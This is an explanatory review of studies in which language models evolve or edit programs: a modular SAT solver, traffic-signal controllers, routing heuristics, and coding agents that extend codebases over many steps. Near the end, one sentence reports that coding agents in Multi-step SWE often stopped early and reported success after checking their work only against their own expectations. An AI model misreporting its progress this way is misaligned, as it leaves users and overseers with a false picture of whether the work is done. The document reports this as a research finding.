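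The instruction that helped with small functions may not help much in large projects. Luo and colleagues found that asking for minimal patches in large projects barely reduced patch size, and they link large patches to repeated revision and to the amount of surrounding code in the prompt. When they applied existing methods for shrinking patches to four systems, the systems solved between 49 and 217 fewer tasks. They then trained a small model to rewrite finished patches more concisely. Before rewriting, the patches changed an average of 242% more lines than developers' patches did. Afterward, they changed 4% more, and none of the four systems solved fewer tasks.

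## A SAT solver rebuilt as separate functions

Dividing a program into modules before a model edits it can limit interference between edits. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a SAT solver, a kind of program whose parts are unusually hard to separate.

A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true or false values for its variables that make the formula true, or proves that no such values exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. The formula is a list of *clauses*, and every clause must hold. Suppose the clauses are "not *a*, or *b*", "not *a*, or not *b*" and "*a* or *c*". If the solver tries *a* = true, the first clause forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false. The solver learns a new clause, "not *a*", from this conflict and undoes its choice. Since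 *a* must now be false, the third clause forces *c* to be true.

Real formulas can have millions of variables, so a solver's speed depends on heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing the next variable, restarting the search and deleting learned clauses before they fill the memory. After every conflict, the solver updates scores, counters and ordered lists that several of these heuristics use, so changing one variable in the code may require changes in many places.

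Two leading solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, are also hundreds of thousands of tokens long, more than the models in the experiment could read at once. Sun and colleagues therefore started from MiniSat, an older and simpler solver. They added one newer technique, moved seven decisions into separate functions, and called the result ModSAT. In their system AutoModSAT, a language model rewrites those functions.

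### Seven functions and three principles

Two of the seven functions control when the solver restarts and how far back it goes. Two more control when and how it changes the value (true or false) it tries first for each variable. One determines when to delete learned clauses, and the last two update the scores that rank variables and clauses.

Sun and colleagues followed three principles:

- **Keep each function simple and focused.** The original solver checked whether to restart, delete clauses or change first values inside one long search function. In ModSAT, each check is a function of a few lines.
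- **Put shared information in class variables.** The researchers moved variables that only one function could see into the solver object, where all seven can use them. The prompt lists the relevant ones.
- **Prevent bugs in advance.** They loaded common libraries and wrote versions of `max` and `min` that accept mixed number types, so that some typical mistakes would still compile.

### The search loop

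Before the main search, AutoModSAT tests new versions of each function separately on half of a dataset and keeps the four or so most promising functions. It also revises its own prompt to get more varied code. It groups the generated functions into clusters of similar code and measures their variety by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of functions in cluster *i*. If all the functions are alike, *H* is zero.

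The main search then makes 50 proposals:

1. The system picks a function at random. According to the pseudocode, the number of functions per proposal is also random and averages one, so some proposals change two or more together.
2. A language model, the coder, writes a replacement.
3. A second model rejects code that does the same thing as the original. Sun and colleagues call this model the evaluator, though it only reads the code.
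4. The system compiles and runs the solver. If that fails, a third model, the repairer, receives the error message and tries to fix the code.
5. The new version replaces the incumbent if its score on the dataset is at least as good.

The score is *PAR-2*, the average running time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit, so lower is better. With a 100-second limit, a solver that takes 80 seconds on one problem and fails on two others has a PAR-2 of (80 + 200 + 200)/3 = 160.

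Sun and colleagues independently checked the final solvers' answers, and all of them passed. They substituted each solution back into the formula and ran an external proof checker whenever a solver reported that no solution existed.

### Results on 11 datasets

The datasets came from SAT competitions, puzzle generators and a chip-design application. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also tuned the existing solvers using 50 trials per dataset of SMAC, one of the numerical optimizers from the autoresearch comparison. The table shows average PAR-2 scores over ten runs with a limit of 5,000 seconds.

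| Dataset | ModSAT | ModSAT, tuned | Kissat | Kissat, tuned | AutoModSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 208 | 209 | 191 | 156 | 141 |
| Register allocation | 7,149 | 6,879 | 8,501 | 6,303 | 1,178 |
| Social golfer | 7,883 | 7,691 | 7,564 | 7,499 | 7,254 |
| Hash tables | 83 | 67 | 457 | 455 | 61 |
| Argumentation 2023 | 4,705 | 3,651 | 3,318 | 3,123 | 3,228 |
| Argumentation 2024 | 2,738 | 1,403 | 540 | 170 | 233 |
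| Hamiltonian cycles | 581 | 228 | 457 | 295 | 133 |
| Minesweeper | 9.2 | 7.8 | 145 | 48 | 7.3 |
| Knight's tour | 8,766 | 8,175 | 8,794 | 8,521 | 7,830 |
| Zamkeller | 3,473 | 2,861 | 2,219 | 488 | 2,053 |
| Circuit checking | 830 | 648 | 627 | 419 | 375 |

Sun and colleagues report an improvement of over 40% over ModSAT and over 30% over the leading solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL. In the published scores, where lower is better, the average reduction is 43% relative to ModSAT and about the same relative to the other two. Tuning ModSAT's eight numerical settings lowered its score by about 20%, so rewriting the functions lowered it roughly twice as much.

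Some of ModSAT's lead over Kissat predates the model's edits. On Minesweeper, the unedited ModSAT was already about 16 times as fast as Kissat, and the edits only lowered its score from 9.2 to 7.3.

The search and the final comparison used the same problems, so these results are not held-out. But Sun and colleagues also ran the solvers on new problems from five of the same categories, and AutoModSAT had the best score of eight solvers in all five. Its scores were 11% to 86% lower than ModSAT's, where lower is better.

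The gains often failed to carry over to other kinds of problem, and an edit that helped on one kind can hurt on another. On register allocation, all ten of the solvers evolved on other datasets did worse than unedited ModSAT, and one of them solved nothing. On knight's tours, all ten did better than ModSAT.

The final solver did better with a moderate rate of failed edits than with a low or high one. When DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, wrote the code at a temperature of 0.2, only 7.9% of its functions failed, and the solver scored 509 on circuit checking, where lower is better. At 0.7, 22.8% failed, but the code was more varied, which made up for the extra failures, and the score improved to 379. At 1.0, 41.6% failed and the score worsened to 646.

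### The effect of removing the modules

Sun and colleagues then removed one component of AutoModSAT at a time. In the version without modules, the model edited the original solver, which had the same heuristics but not the separate functions.

| Dataset | Unedited ModSAT | No modules | No preliminary search | Hand-written prompts | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 209 | 200 | 178 | 180 | 141 |
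| Register allocation | 7,213 | 5,120 | 1,921 | 3,055 | 1,178 |
| Social golfer | 7,836 | 7,602 | 7,420 | 7,589 | 7,265 |
| Hash tables | 83.3 | 80.1 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 60.8 |
| Argumentation 2023 | 4,695 | 4,002 | 3,310 | 3,535 | 3,230 |
| Argumentation 2024 | 2,746 | 780 | 306 | 465 | 232 |
| Hamiltonian cycles | 577 | 355 | 163 | 310 | 133 |
| Minesweeper | 9.12 | 9.06 | 7.88 | 9.90 | 7.36 |
| Knight's tour | 8,770 | 8,620 | 8,088 | 8,121 | 7,816 |
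| Zamkeller | 3,485 | 2,622 | 2,490 | 2,456 | 2,053 |
| Circuit checking | 825 | 931 | 510 | 722 | 376 |

Removing the modules caused the largest loss on 10 of the 11 datasets. On Minesweeper, using hand-written prompts caused a larger loss. On average, the system achieved 76% of its full gain over ModSAT without the preliminary search, 48% with hand-written prompts and 30% without modules.

On circuit checking, the version without modules ended up worse than the solver it started from, which shouldn't happen in a loop that keeps only improvements. One possible reason is that the search gave the solver only 800 seconds per problem, while the final test allowed 5,000. The search could therefore have kept an edit that helped with quick problems but slowed down the hardest ones.

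The comparison is useful because both versions had the same heuristics at the start and the same search method. But removing the modules changed several things at once:

- The model had to read and rewrite longer stretches of code.
- It lost access to the shared variables, and probably also the libraries and `max` and `min` functions that prevented compilation errors. A monolithic program could have these too.
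- It lost the experts' choice of seven decisions that were worth changing.
- The preliminary search had no separate functions to choose from, so removing the modules probably disabled much of that as well.

The published failure rates cover only the modular solver, so it is also unclear whether the model broke the original solver more often or just suggested worse changes to it. The 30% therefore measures the effect of all the experts' preparation, including but not limited to the module boundaries. Code length may matter less for newer models, since the agents in SWE-Opt worked on libraries of about 200,000 lines by opening the files they needed.

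### A useful change outside the seven functions

Zamkeller, a puzzle about ordering whole numbers, is the clearest case in which the modules hurt performance. Tuned Kissat scored 488 and AutoModSAT 2,053, where lower is better. CaDiCaL also beat AutoModSAT, scoring 1,930 before tuning and 726 after.

To find out why tuning helped so much, Sun and colleagues started from Kissat's default settings and changed one setting at a time to its tuned value.

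| Kissat settings | PAR-2 on Zamkeller |
|---|---|
| Default | 2,230 |
| `eliminate` off | 561 |
| `simplify` off | 496 |
| Both off | 488 |
| All tuned values | 487 |
| Only `target` changed, to 0 | 4,139 |

The two switches control *preprocessing*, in which the solver simplifies the formula and removes variables. This normally saves time, but on Zamkeller it hurt performance. Turning off `simplify` alone produced nearly all of the improvement. None of AutoModSAT's seven functions controls preprocessing, so rewriting them could not make this change.

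The missing switches were only part of the problem. When Sun and colleagues turned off preprocessing by hand, AutoModSAT's solver improved but remained far behind tuned Kissat, because ModSAT is a weak solver for this puzzle.

The `target` setting is another example of edits that depend on each other. Its tuned value worsened the score when used alone, nearly doubling it, but did no visible harm when combined with the other tuned values.

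### Constants in the generated code

ModSAT's original restart function always returned to the beginning of the search. One of the model's replacements keeps two running averages of how difficult recent conflicts were. The fast average gives its previous value a weight of 0.9 and the slow one 0.99. If the fast average is more than 1.2 times the slow one, the solver restarts completely. If the ratio is between 1.0 and 1.2, it goes back halfway, and otherwise it undoes only the last decision.

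Sun and colleagues warn that constants like these are simply what the model wrote and have no explanation. AutoModSAT tests them only as part of the whole function and has no later step for tuning them. Some may do nothing. In a function that adjusts clause scores, the model multiplies the adjustment by

1 − 0.01 × (queue length / 50)

and adds a rule that this factor may not fall below 0.8. The queue holds at most 500 entries, so the factor never falls below 0.9 and the rule never applies.

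The model could edit only the code inside each module, but its edits could still affect code elsewhere. After every 16th restart, the restart function deletes learned clauses, although ModSAT has a separate function for deciding when to do that. The restart function also stores its averages in static variables, which all solvers in the same process share. The experiments ran one solver per process, but Sun and colleagues point out that this sharing would cause problems in parallel solvers. Another generated function resets a shared conflict count that some of the model's other functions read.

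### A template that limits the whole algorithm

In *A2DEPT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a fixed structure gave the worst results instead of the best. The paper compares a system that evolves complete programs for planning problems with a version in which the model could fill in only one part of a fixed template. The table shows how much worse the solutions were than the best known ones.

| Version | Delivery routes | Workshop schedules |
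|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.79% | 18.95% |
| Fixed chance of small and large edits | 9.59% | 19.78% |
| Random choice of programs to edit | 10.32% | 20.02% |
| No return to older programs | 12.73% | 22.11% |
| Fixed template | 16.15% | 26.30% |

The template builds a solution step by step, each time taking the choice that a function written by the model scores highest. It never reverses a choice, so even an excellent scoring function cannot correct an early mistake. In AutoModSAT, the fixed part was a complete solver that could already undo a choice and try another.

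The result on workshop schedules reversed when Chen and colleagues ran four other systems with a different template, which starts from a complete schedule and improves it with moves designed by experts. All four then beat A2DEPT, with schedules between 10.8% and 14.7% worse than the best known, compared with 26.6% to 28.2% with the step-by-step template. Most of the improvement came from the experts' moves, since replacing the model's guidance with random numbers made the schedules only modestly worse. On the other three tasks, A2DEPT beat the four systems with either template.

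In a pilot study on the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), solutions improved as the model controlled more of the program, but more of its programs failed to run. A2DEPT therefore protects some functions from small edits. A language model sorts the functions into strategies and basic definitions, such as distance calculations, and small edits may change only the strategies. Large edits can rewrite the main function, after which the system writes any missing functions and sorts them all again, so the set of protected functions can change.

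Some programs still fail because the model replaced sets with a more compact format in one part while other parts expected sets. Chen and colleagues also say that their programs are the size of research prototypes, and that industrial code would need more support for managing modules. A2DEPT is therefore weak evidence against dividing up a program as large as a SAT solver.

### Good modules that work badly together

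Combining the best version of each module may not produce the best program, even when the modules cover every part of an algorithm. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, studied a method that improves a route by repeatedly removing some stops and putting them back elsewhere. They split it into seven modules, including the rules for removing stops, reinserting them and accepting the new route. In the simplest setup, Gemini 3 Flash evolved each module while the other six stayed in their standard form, and the researchers then combined the best versions of all seven.

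The evolved programs beat a tuned standard version in all 24 combinations of problem, time budget and test set. On the largest held-out delivery problems, routes improved from 12.0% worse than the best known to 2.7% worse. The comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned only four constants in the standard version but evolved each module for 300 generations.

Yu and colleagues also tested each module alone and in combination. One evolved module, a new rule for how many stops to remove, reduced the standard program's average gap to the best known routes from 2.61% to 1.08% in 60-second runs. But the rule worsened the fully evolved program, whose gap fell from 0.40% to 0.19% when the researchers restored the standard rule.

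Small differences in these timed tests are unreliable. In one test, a module identical to the standard one seemed to reduce the gap by 19%, apparently because the computer ran at a different speed that day. The halving here is much larger, so the conflict between modules is probably real.

Prompts that assigned the model different expert roles, such as statistician or physicist, led to a similar result. They produced better modules than single-role prompts in 23 of 28 comparisons. But on the traveling salesman problem, the program assembled from those modules did worse on every test set and under every budget. Yu and colleagues conclude that "better modules do not necessarily sum to a better algorithm".

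One remedy is to evolve the modules one at a time, using the versions already selected for earlier modules. With 1,000 iterations, this reduced the average gap on the traveling salesman problem from 0.82% to 0.56%, but increased it on delivery problems from 1.05% to 1.34%.

### Functions that outlive their programs

*PACE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the modules but drops the fixed set of slots for them. Its system stores useful functions in a library, where they remain after the programs they came from are discarded. By default, a program can call up to three stored functions, and the model can write the rest freely.

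When PACE adds a stored function to a program, it records whether the new program beats its parent. A function with *s* successes and *f* failures has the distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), whose mean is

(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

To choose the next function, PACE draws a random value from each function's distribution and picks the function with the highest value. A function with three successes and one failure has a mean of 0.67 and will often be chosen, but functions with few trials are still chosen sometimes.

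With GPT-4o-mini, PACE's best racing program scored 98.9 on test tracks, compared with 84.2 for the best of five other code-evolving systems. On a two-legged walking task, PACE scored 133.7 and the best of the other five scored 15.4, though a neural network reached 322.4. PACE also found the shortest routes on most of the traveling salesman tests, by small margins.

How the functions were connected seems to have mattered as much as the functions themselves. One of PACE's operations keeps the same stored functions but changes their order, their parameters and the code around them. Without it, the average racing score in training fell from 92.4 to 79.4, the largest drop in the ablation. Scores varied by eight to ten points over three runs, so the drop is suggestive evidence at best. Xie and colleagues also say that judging functions separately may not work when they depend strongly on each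 other.

### Where to draw the boundaries

A fixed decomposition protects a program best when the code outside the modules already works well and the model would struggle to edit it safely, as was true of ModSAT on most datasets. The decomposition limits the search when the main weakness is in that fixed code, such as harmful preprocessing or a template that cannot reverse its choices, because better code inside the modules cannot compensate for it.

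Researchers can often check for this before the search begins. The Zamkeller test changed 11 of Kissat's settings one at a time and identified preprocessing as the part that mattered. A similar test on each new dataset could show which decisions to put into modules. It would miss weaknesses that no existing setting controls, so occasionally editing the fixed part would still be useful, as long as the evaluator scores the whole program.

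## A traffic-signal controller split into three modules

Without its modules, AutoModSAT lost about 70% of its gains, though that test also removed much of the experts' preparation. *EvoSignal* (2026) includes a similar test on a traffic-light control program. The version without modules reached almost the same best score, but its results varied more from run to run.

The program runs at every junction of a simulated road network. Every 30 seconds it chooses one of four *phases*, which are sets of movements that can safely have a green light together: east–west through traffic, north–south through traffic, left turns from the east and west roads, and left turns from the north and south roads. Changing phase requires five seconds of yellow light. The main searches used one hour of traffic in Jinan, China, with 12 junctions and 6,295 vehicles.

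Two DeepSeek-V4 models revise the program during the search but play no part once it controls the lights. They can edit three functions. The feature module turns vehicle counts into figures for each phase, such as the number of vehicles waiting. The ranking module uses these figures to give each phase a local score, *q*. The network module calculates an adjustment, *r*, based on traffic elsewhere. The final score of phase *k* is

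*s*ₖ = *q*ₖ + *g* × *r*ₖ,

where *g* is a weight that can turn the adjustment off. The phase with the highest score gets the green light.

### One decision at a junction

One of the ranking rules that a model wrote during the search is

*q* = pressure + 0.4 × waiting + 0.1 × approaching − 0.15 × downstream + 0.8 × fullest lane.

Pressure compares the queues before the junction with those beyond it. "Downstream" is the number of vehicles already on the roads that the phase would send traffic into, and "fullest lane" is the number of vehicles in the phase's busiest lane, divided by 20. A phase that has gone more than four decisions without a green light gets a bonus of

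0.5 × (decisions − 4) × (1 + 0.1 × waiting).

The rule also multiplies the current phase's score by 0.3 once its elapsed time reaches 6.

The table shows this rule applied to invented traffic counts. In this example, north–south traffic is heavier across the network, so the network module adds 0.3 to the north–south through phase.

| Phase | Pressure | Waiting | Approaching | Downstream | Fullest lane | Decisions since green | Local score | Final score |
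|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west through (green now) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| North–south through | 5 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 6.64 | 6.94 |
| East–west left | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| North–south left | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 8 | 6.76 | 6.76 |

The north–south left turn has the highest local score because it gets a 3-point bonus for going so long without a green light. The network adjustment then puts north–south through traffic ahead of it.

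Without the factor of 0.3, the current phase would have scored 8.8 and stayed green. The model's explanation describes this factor as a safeguard that applies after six steps, or three minutes. But the program receives the elapsed time in seconds, and at least 25 seconds have passed at every decision after the first, so the rule penalizes the current phase at almost every decision, not just after a long green light. The faulty line looks fine on its own, as in the robot example with the delayed sensor.

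### An edit to the ranking module

This ranking rule came from an edit at iteration 92. The parent program scored 0.3930, below an earlier program's 0.3961. The model's prompt contained an instruction to focus on the ranking module, a diagnostic report, and an archive of earlier strategies with their results. The report described queues peaking in the third quarter of the hour and included a suggestion to make the priorities more sensitive as queues grew.

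The model instead removed a weight that depended on congestion and several other additions, and restored a simpler rule from the archive. It also deleted the calculations in the feature module that the restored rule didn't use. Average travel time fell from 277.7 to 276.4 seconds, the average queue from 163.9 to 161.7 vehicles, and waiting time from 36.5 to 35.6 seconds. The score returned to 0.3961.

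The edit therefore undid earlier damage, much like the returning lines in EvoTrace. It also restored the mistaken threshold, which was already in the archived rule. The mistake may have helped, because it favors frequent phase changes. The best program from the main search deliberately favors them too, multiplying the current phase's score by 0.4 and the other phases' scores by 0.95.

That program's lineage also includes a harmful edit. At iteration 130, a change to the weights improved travel time and queues but worsened waiting time and the total score. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected the edit, but EvoSignal kept the resulting program in its database, and the best program developed from it.

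### Diagnostics and total scores

EvoSignal's score combines average travel time *T*, the average number of queued vehicles *Q*, and waiting time *W*, which is how long stopped vehicles have been standing on average:

*S* = 0.4/(1 + *T*/100) + 0.3/(1 + *Q*/100) + 0.3/(1 + *W*/50).

EvoSignal uses ordinary code to analyze a record of the simulation and show the model what contributed to this total. For each phase, it compares the average number of waiting vehicles with the share of decisions that chose the phase. For example, if a left turn had 40% of the queue but was chosen in 5% of decisions, the ranking rule might be placing it too low. The analysis also shows where and when queues build up and how often the lights change.

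Fixed rules turn these figures into up to four suggestions. A waiting time above 75 seconds, for example, triggers a suggestion to check the rules for keeping a light green. The figures cannot prove which choices caused the waits. A phase with a long queue may rarely get a green light because the road beyond it is full.

In one case, the report showed a late peak in congestion and lights that changed at 95.5% of decisions. The model changed the program to account for pressure and downstream traffic, and waiting time fell from 37.2 to 34.2 seconds. Travel time and queues also improved. But the edit did not directly address the frequent light changes, so it is unclear how much the report contributed.

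*SignalClaw* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from diagnostics in another traffic system, tested on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. With GPT-5.4, programs improved on the starting program by 47.3% when the prompt included traffic diagnostics, by 26.8% when it included only the results and a general request to do better, and by 21.5% with randomly chosen advice. Each figure comes from one search, so some of the difference may be luck.

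### Three searches per version

The researchers ran three searches for each version of EvoSignal and for the OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve frameworks. EvoSignal builds on OpenEvolve's code, and both frameworks used the same three modules.

| Version | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSignal | 0.3973 | 0.0005 | 0.3977 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.3944 | 0.0030 | 0.3975 |
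| ShinkaEvolve | 0.3958 | 0.0018 | 0.3977 |
| EvoSignal without modules | 0.3940 | 0.0032 | 0.3977 |
| EvoSignal without diagnostics | 0.3945 | 0.0027 | 0.3965 |
| EvoSignal without the strategy archive | 0.3966 | 0.0006 | 0.3973 |
| EvoSignal with one starting program | 0.3922 | 0.0054 | 0.3959 |

The version without modules had almost the same best score as the full system, but a lower mean and over six times the standard deviation. In these results, modules made good scores more consistent without raising the best one. The means differed by 0.0033, about as much as the score gained from the edit at iteration 92, which cut travel time by 1.3 seconds and waiting time by 0.9 seconds.

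Consistency is useful because each search costs money. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) identifies variation between runs as an obstacle to reliable progress in this kind of search. But someone who could afford three searches and kept the best program would have done equally well here without modules.

However, three runs of each version are too few to establish that the full system is more consistent. The published figures imply that the runs without modules scored about 0.3977, 0.3926 and 0.3917, while the full system's scored 0.3977, 0.3974 and 0.3968. Two poor runs account for both the lower mean and the greater variation without modules. If both versions were equally likely to produce a poor run, two poor runs out of six would both come from the version without modules one time in five.

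The version without modules also lost guidance that the full system's prompts gave the model. Those prompts directed it to one module at a time and, in the recorded edit, included advice to be cautious with the network module. This guidance alone may have prevented the poor runs. OpenEvolve's results fit this explanation. It had the modules but varied almost as much as the version without them, so modules alone were evidently not enough to make a search consistent. A version with modules but no guidance on how to revise them would have separated the two effects.

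*Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026) gives a little more support for limiting edits. Its system builds a program in blocks and freezes each block it accepts. Removing the freeze hurt predictions more than removing the system's ability to return to an earlier program.

Among EvoSignal's other parts, the starting programs seem to have mattered most. The full system began with 11 programs based on different traffic-control ideas, and each of its three best programs descended from a different one. One search with a single starting program apparently ended near 0.386, barely above its initial score of 0.384. The searches with one starting program also produced fewer valid programs, which may partly explain their weaker results.

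Without diagnostics, even the best run was worse. Removing the archive reduced the final mean only slightly, although the successful edit at iteration 92 apparently came from the archive. The archive seems mainly to have sped up the search, since the best score so far averaged 0.3954 over the whole run with it and 0.3944 without it.

### Transfer to other traffic

The researchers took the best program from the main search and ran it unchanged on four other hours of traffic, two from the same roads in Jinan and two from a network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou. They compared it with 12 existing controllers, including fixed timers, neural networks and language models that choose phases directly. Lower waiting times and ranks are better.

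| Traffic | Best existing waiting time (s) | EvoSignal waiting time (s) | Change | Rank on travel time | Rank on queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 (used in search) | 43.2 | 34.3 | −21% | 5 | 4 |
| Jinan 2 | 38.3 | 31.7 | −17% | 3 | 3 |
| Jinan 3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | −17% | 3 | 3 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 36.8 | 29.6 | −20% | 5 | 5 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 61.7 | 31.3 | −49% | 1 | 1 |

EvoSignal's reduction in waiting time carried over well, but the programs from OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve also beat all 12 controllers on waiting time in all five cases, and ShinkaEvolve's had shorter waits than EvoSignal's in each. The researchers did not report transfer results for the version without modules, so modularity may not have contributed to this success.

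A second EvoSignal program, evolved with more weight on travel time and queues, ranked first or second on all three measures in the four new cases. Transfer was easier here than for AutoModSAT, whose edits often failed on other kinds of problem, because the junctions all had the same four phases and fairly similar traffic. When the researchers raised Jinan's traffic to 24,000 vehicles an hour, vehicles waited an average of 197 seconds under EvoSignal's three programs and 116 seconds under ShinkaEvolve's.

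### A record of what each edit changed

EvoSignal's diagnostics describe how one program behaves. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, instead recorded which edits went with which changes in the results. Their system divides each program into named components, which are its functions and top-level constants. After every evaluation, it lists the components that differ from the parent program and the change in every metric:

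*C* = {components whose code differs}, Δ = new metrics − parent's metrics.

The model sees the ten most recent entries. When progress stalls, the system also compares programs with the one that started the search. An edit to a strong program may lower its score, but if the series of edits leading to it has raised the score a lot overall, the direction may still be worth pursuing. Ordinary code produces these records without extra evaluations or model calls.

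Lin and colleagues tested the method on programs that search a document collection and then ask a language model to put the results in order. The score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top, and it is the product of two other metrics:

score = best score possible with the retrieved documents × share of it achieved.

In one recorded edit, the model removed a constant, halved the number of documents retrieved from 100 to 50, and raised the number compared at once from 15 to 20. The score fell from 0.383 to 0.285, the best possible score from 0.481 to 0.400, and the share of that best score achieved from 0.796 to 0.712. Both retrieval and ordering therefore got worse, with retrieval accounting for more of the loss. But the changes were scored together, so the record cannot establish which one made the ordering worse.

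The comparison used AdaEvolve, another evolutionary framework, with and without these records. The same Qwen model with 35 billion parameters edited the programs and ordered the documents. Over 12 data sets with three runs each, the average held-out score was 0.346 with the records and 0.323 without them. The version with records did better on nine data sets. On ten of the 12, it reached the final search score of AdaEvolve alone after a median of 31 of the 100 iterations. Its programs also used about a third more tokens per query. When the objective included cost, its programs scored 0.305 with 12,676 tokens, compared with 0.296 and 14,243 for AdaEvolve alone.

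Some of the improvement came from just showing the model more metrics. AdaEvolve's held-out average across three data sets was 0.358. Adding metrics raised it to 0.382, and linking them to changed components raised it to 0.403. The benefit of linking them is less certain, because it lowered the score on one of the three data sets and raised the average on the training questions only from 0.448 to 0.454.

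The method gave no advantage on circle packing, which has only one score. On a noise-filtering task with competing goals, it averaged 0.698, compared with 0.651 for AdaEvolve. Linking edits to results seems most useful when one part of a program can improve while another gets worse.

### Inspection, fault-finding and credit

Researchers often describe programs like these as interpretable. This can mean that a person can inspect the logic, that the model can find a fault, or that the evaluator can credit the right edit. A program can have one of these benefits without the others.

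Inspecting a program requires readable code, but not necessarily modules. In EvoSignal's best program, a reader can see that part of the network adjustment adds the same amount to every phase, so it cannot change the decision. The rest normally adds at most 0.3 to one phase before the weight *g* applies, so it matters only when two phases are nearly tied. The search found neither problem because the evaluator measures only traffic.

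There is still little evidence on how easily people can work with such code. In an informal test reported in *SignalClaw*, a co-author who already knew the system found and changed a threshold in less than 30 seconds. Lei and colleagues also checked 50 of the model's descriptions against the code and judged 43 accurate, while the other seven left out details. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that lets people compare evolved programs and then merge or ban them, so that inspection can influence the search.

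To find a fault, a model needs information about where the program went wrong. In *FLARE* (2026), telling the model which line looked suspicious, in addition to the results of running the code, raised the share of solved tasks from 58.3% to 65.1% on one benchmark and from 59.5% to 69.7% on another. But readable feedback is not always informative. In *MoMHa* (2026), a model revised a program that classifies text using several language-model calls. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full records of each example. The researchers think the summary hid which call had failed. For the racing-car controller, by contrast, test results helped more than a full table of logged values.

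Crediting a change with an improvement requires comparing versions of the program. EvoSignal scores whole programs, and one edit often changes several rules, so any credit goes to the edit as a whole.

Even testing each change separately may give a result that holds for only one version of the program. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSignal*, used language models to improve a formula for fixed signal timings at one junction, raising its score by 21.5%. They then tested the changes separately and found that raising the maximum signal cycle, a constant, from 130 to 240 seconds improved the original program by 15.6%. Counting right-turning vehicles made the original program 2.3% worse, but removing that change from the final program made it 3.5% worse. The right-turn rule helped only once the longer cycle gave the program more green time to distribute.

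## Successive changes by coding agents to the same codebase

An evolutionary search can return to an older program after a bad edit, but in a software project each new task usually starts from the code that the last change left behind. A fault that the tests miss stays in the code, and later changes may come to depend on it. Agents that work on a project for months could therefore do more damage than their results on single tasks suggest, though a clean code structure might limit the damage.

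### Extending a program step by step

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight steps each, 196 in all. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later steps add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on the code's structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes every part of the first version to assume Python, it will have a lot to rewrite.

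At each step, the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The requirements describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to design the internal structure itself.

None of the 15 models passed every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests, including those from earlier steps, at 14.8% of steps. It passed all the tests for the new requirements at 28.1% of steps (about 55), but at 26 of those its program failed a test from an earlier step. Some of these failures may not be damage from later edits, because the program may never have passed the earlier test.

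Between the first and last steps of the problems, the share of programs that passed the core tests, which cover behavior stated in the requirements, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. This drop does not establish that the agents' earlier code caused the later failures, because later steps may be harder and an agent that crashed scored zero on all the remaining steps.

The models in this comparison date from spring 2026 or earlier. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) found a similar pattern on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps. Agents often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. When they failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

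### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the structure of the code changed. Their first measure, *structural erosion*, is based on *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each new branch. They gave every function *f* a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10.

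Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and three functions with a complexity of 4 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and each small one has a mass of 4 × √9 = 12, so erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. If an agent splits the large function into two with a complexity of 6 each, erosion drops to zero.

The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

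Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. Seven command-line options each got their own nearly identical pair of branches, although one helper function could have handled them all.

Average erosion was 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' programs, and average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.44. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the open-source projects. It grew about five times faster per step in the agents' programs, but the steps differ in size. Even late in a problem, an agent's step changed lines amounting to about 30% of the program on average, whereas a developer's saved change may alter a few lines in a large, mature project.

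Orlanski and colleagues tested whether two other prompts could prevent the decline. One listed bad coding habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Habits to avoid | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |
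| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Habits to avoid | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
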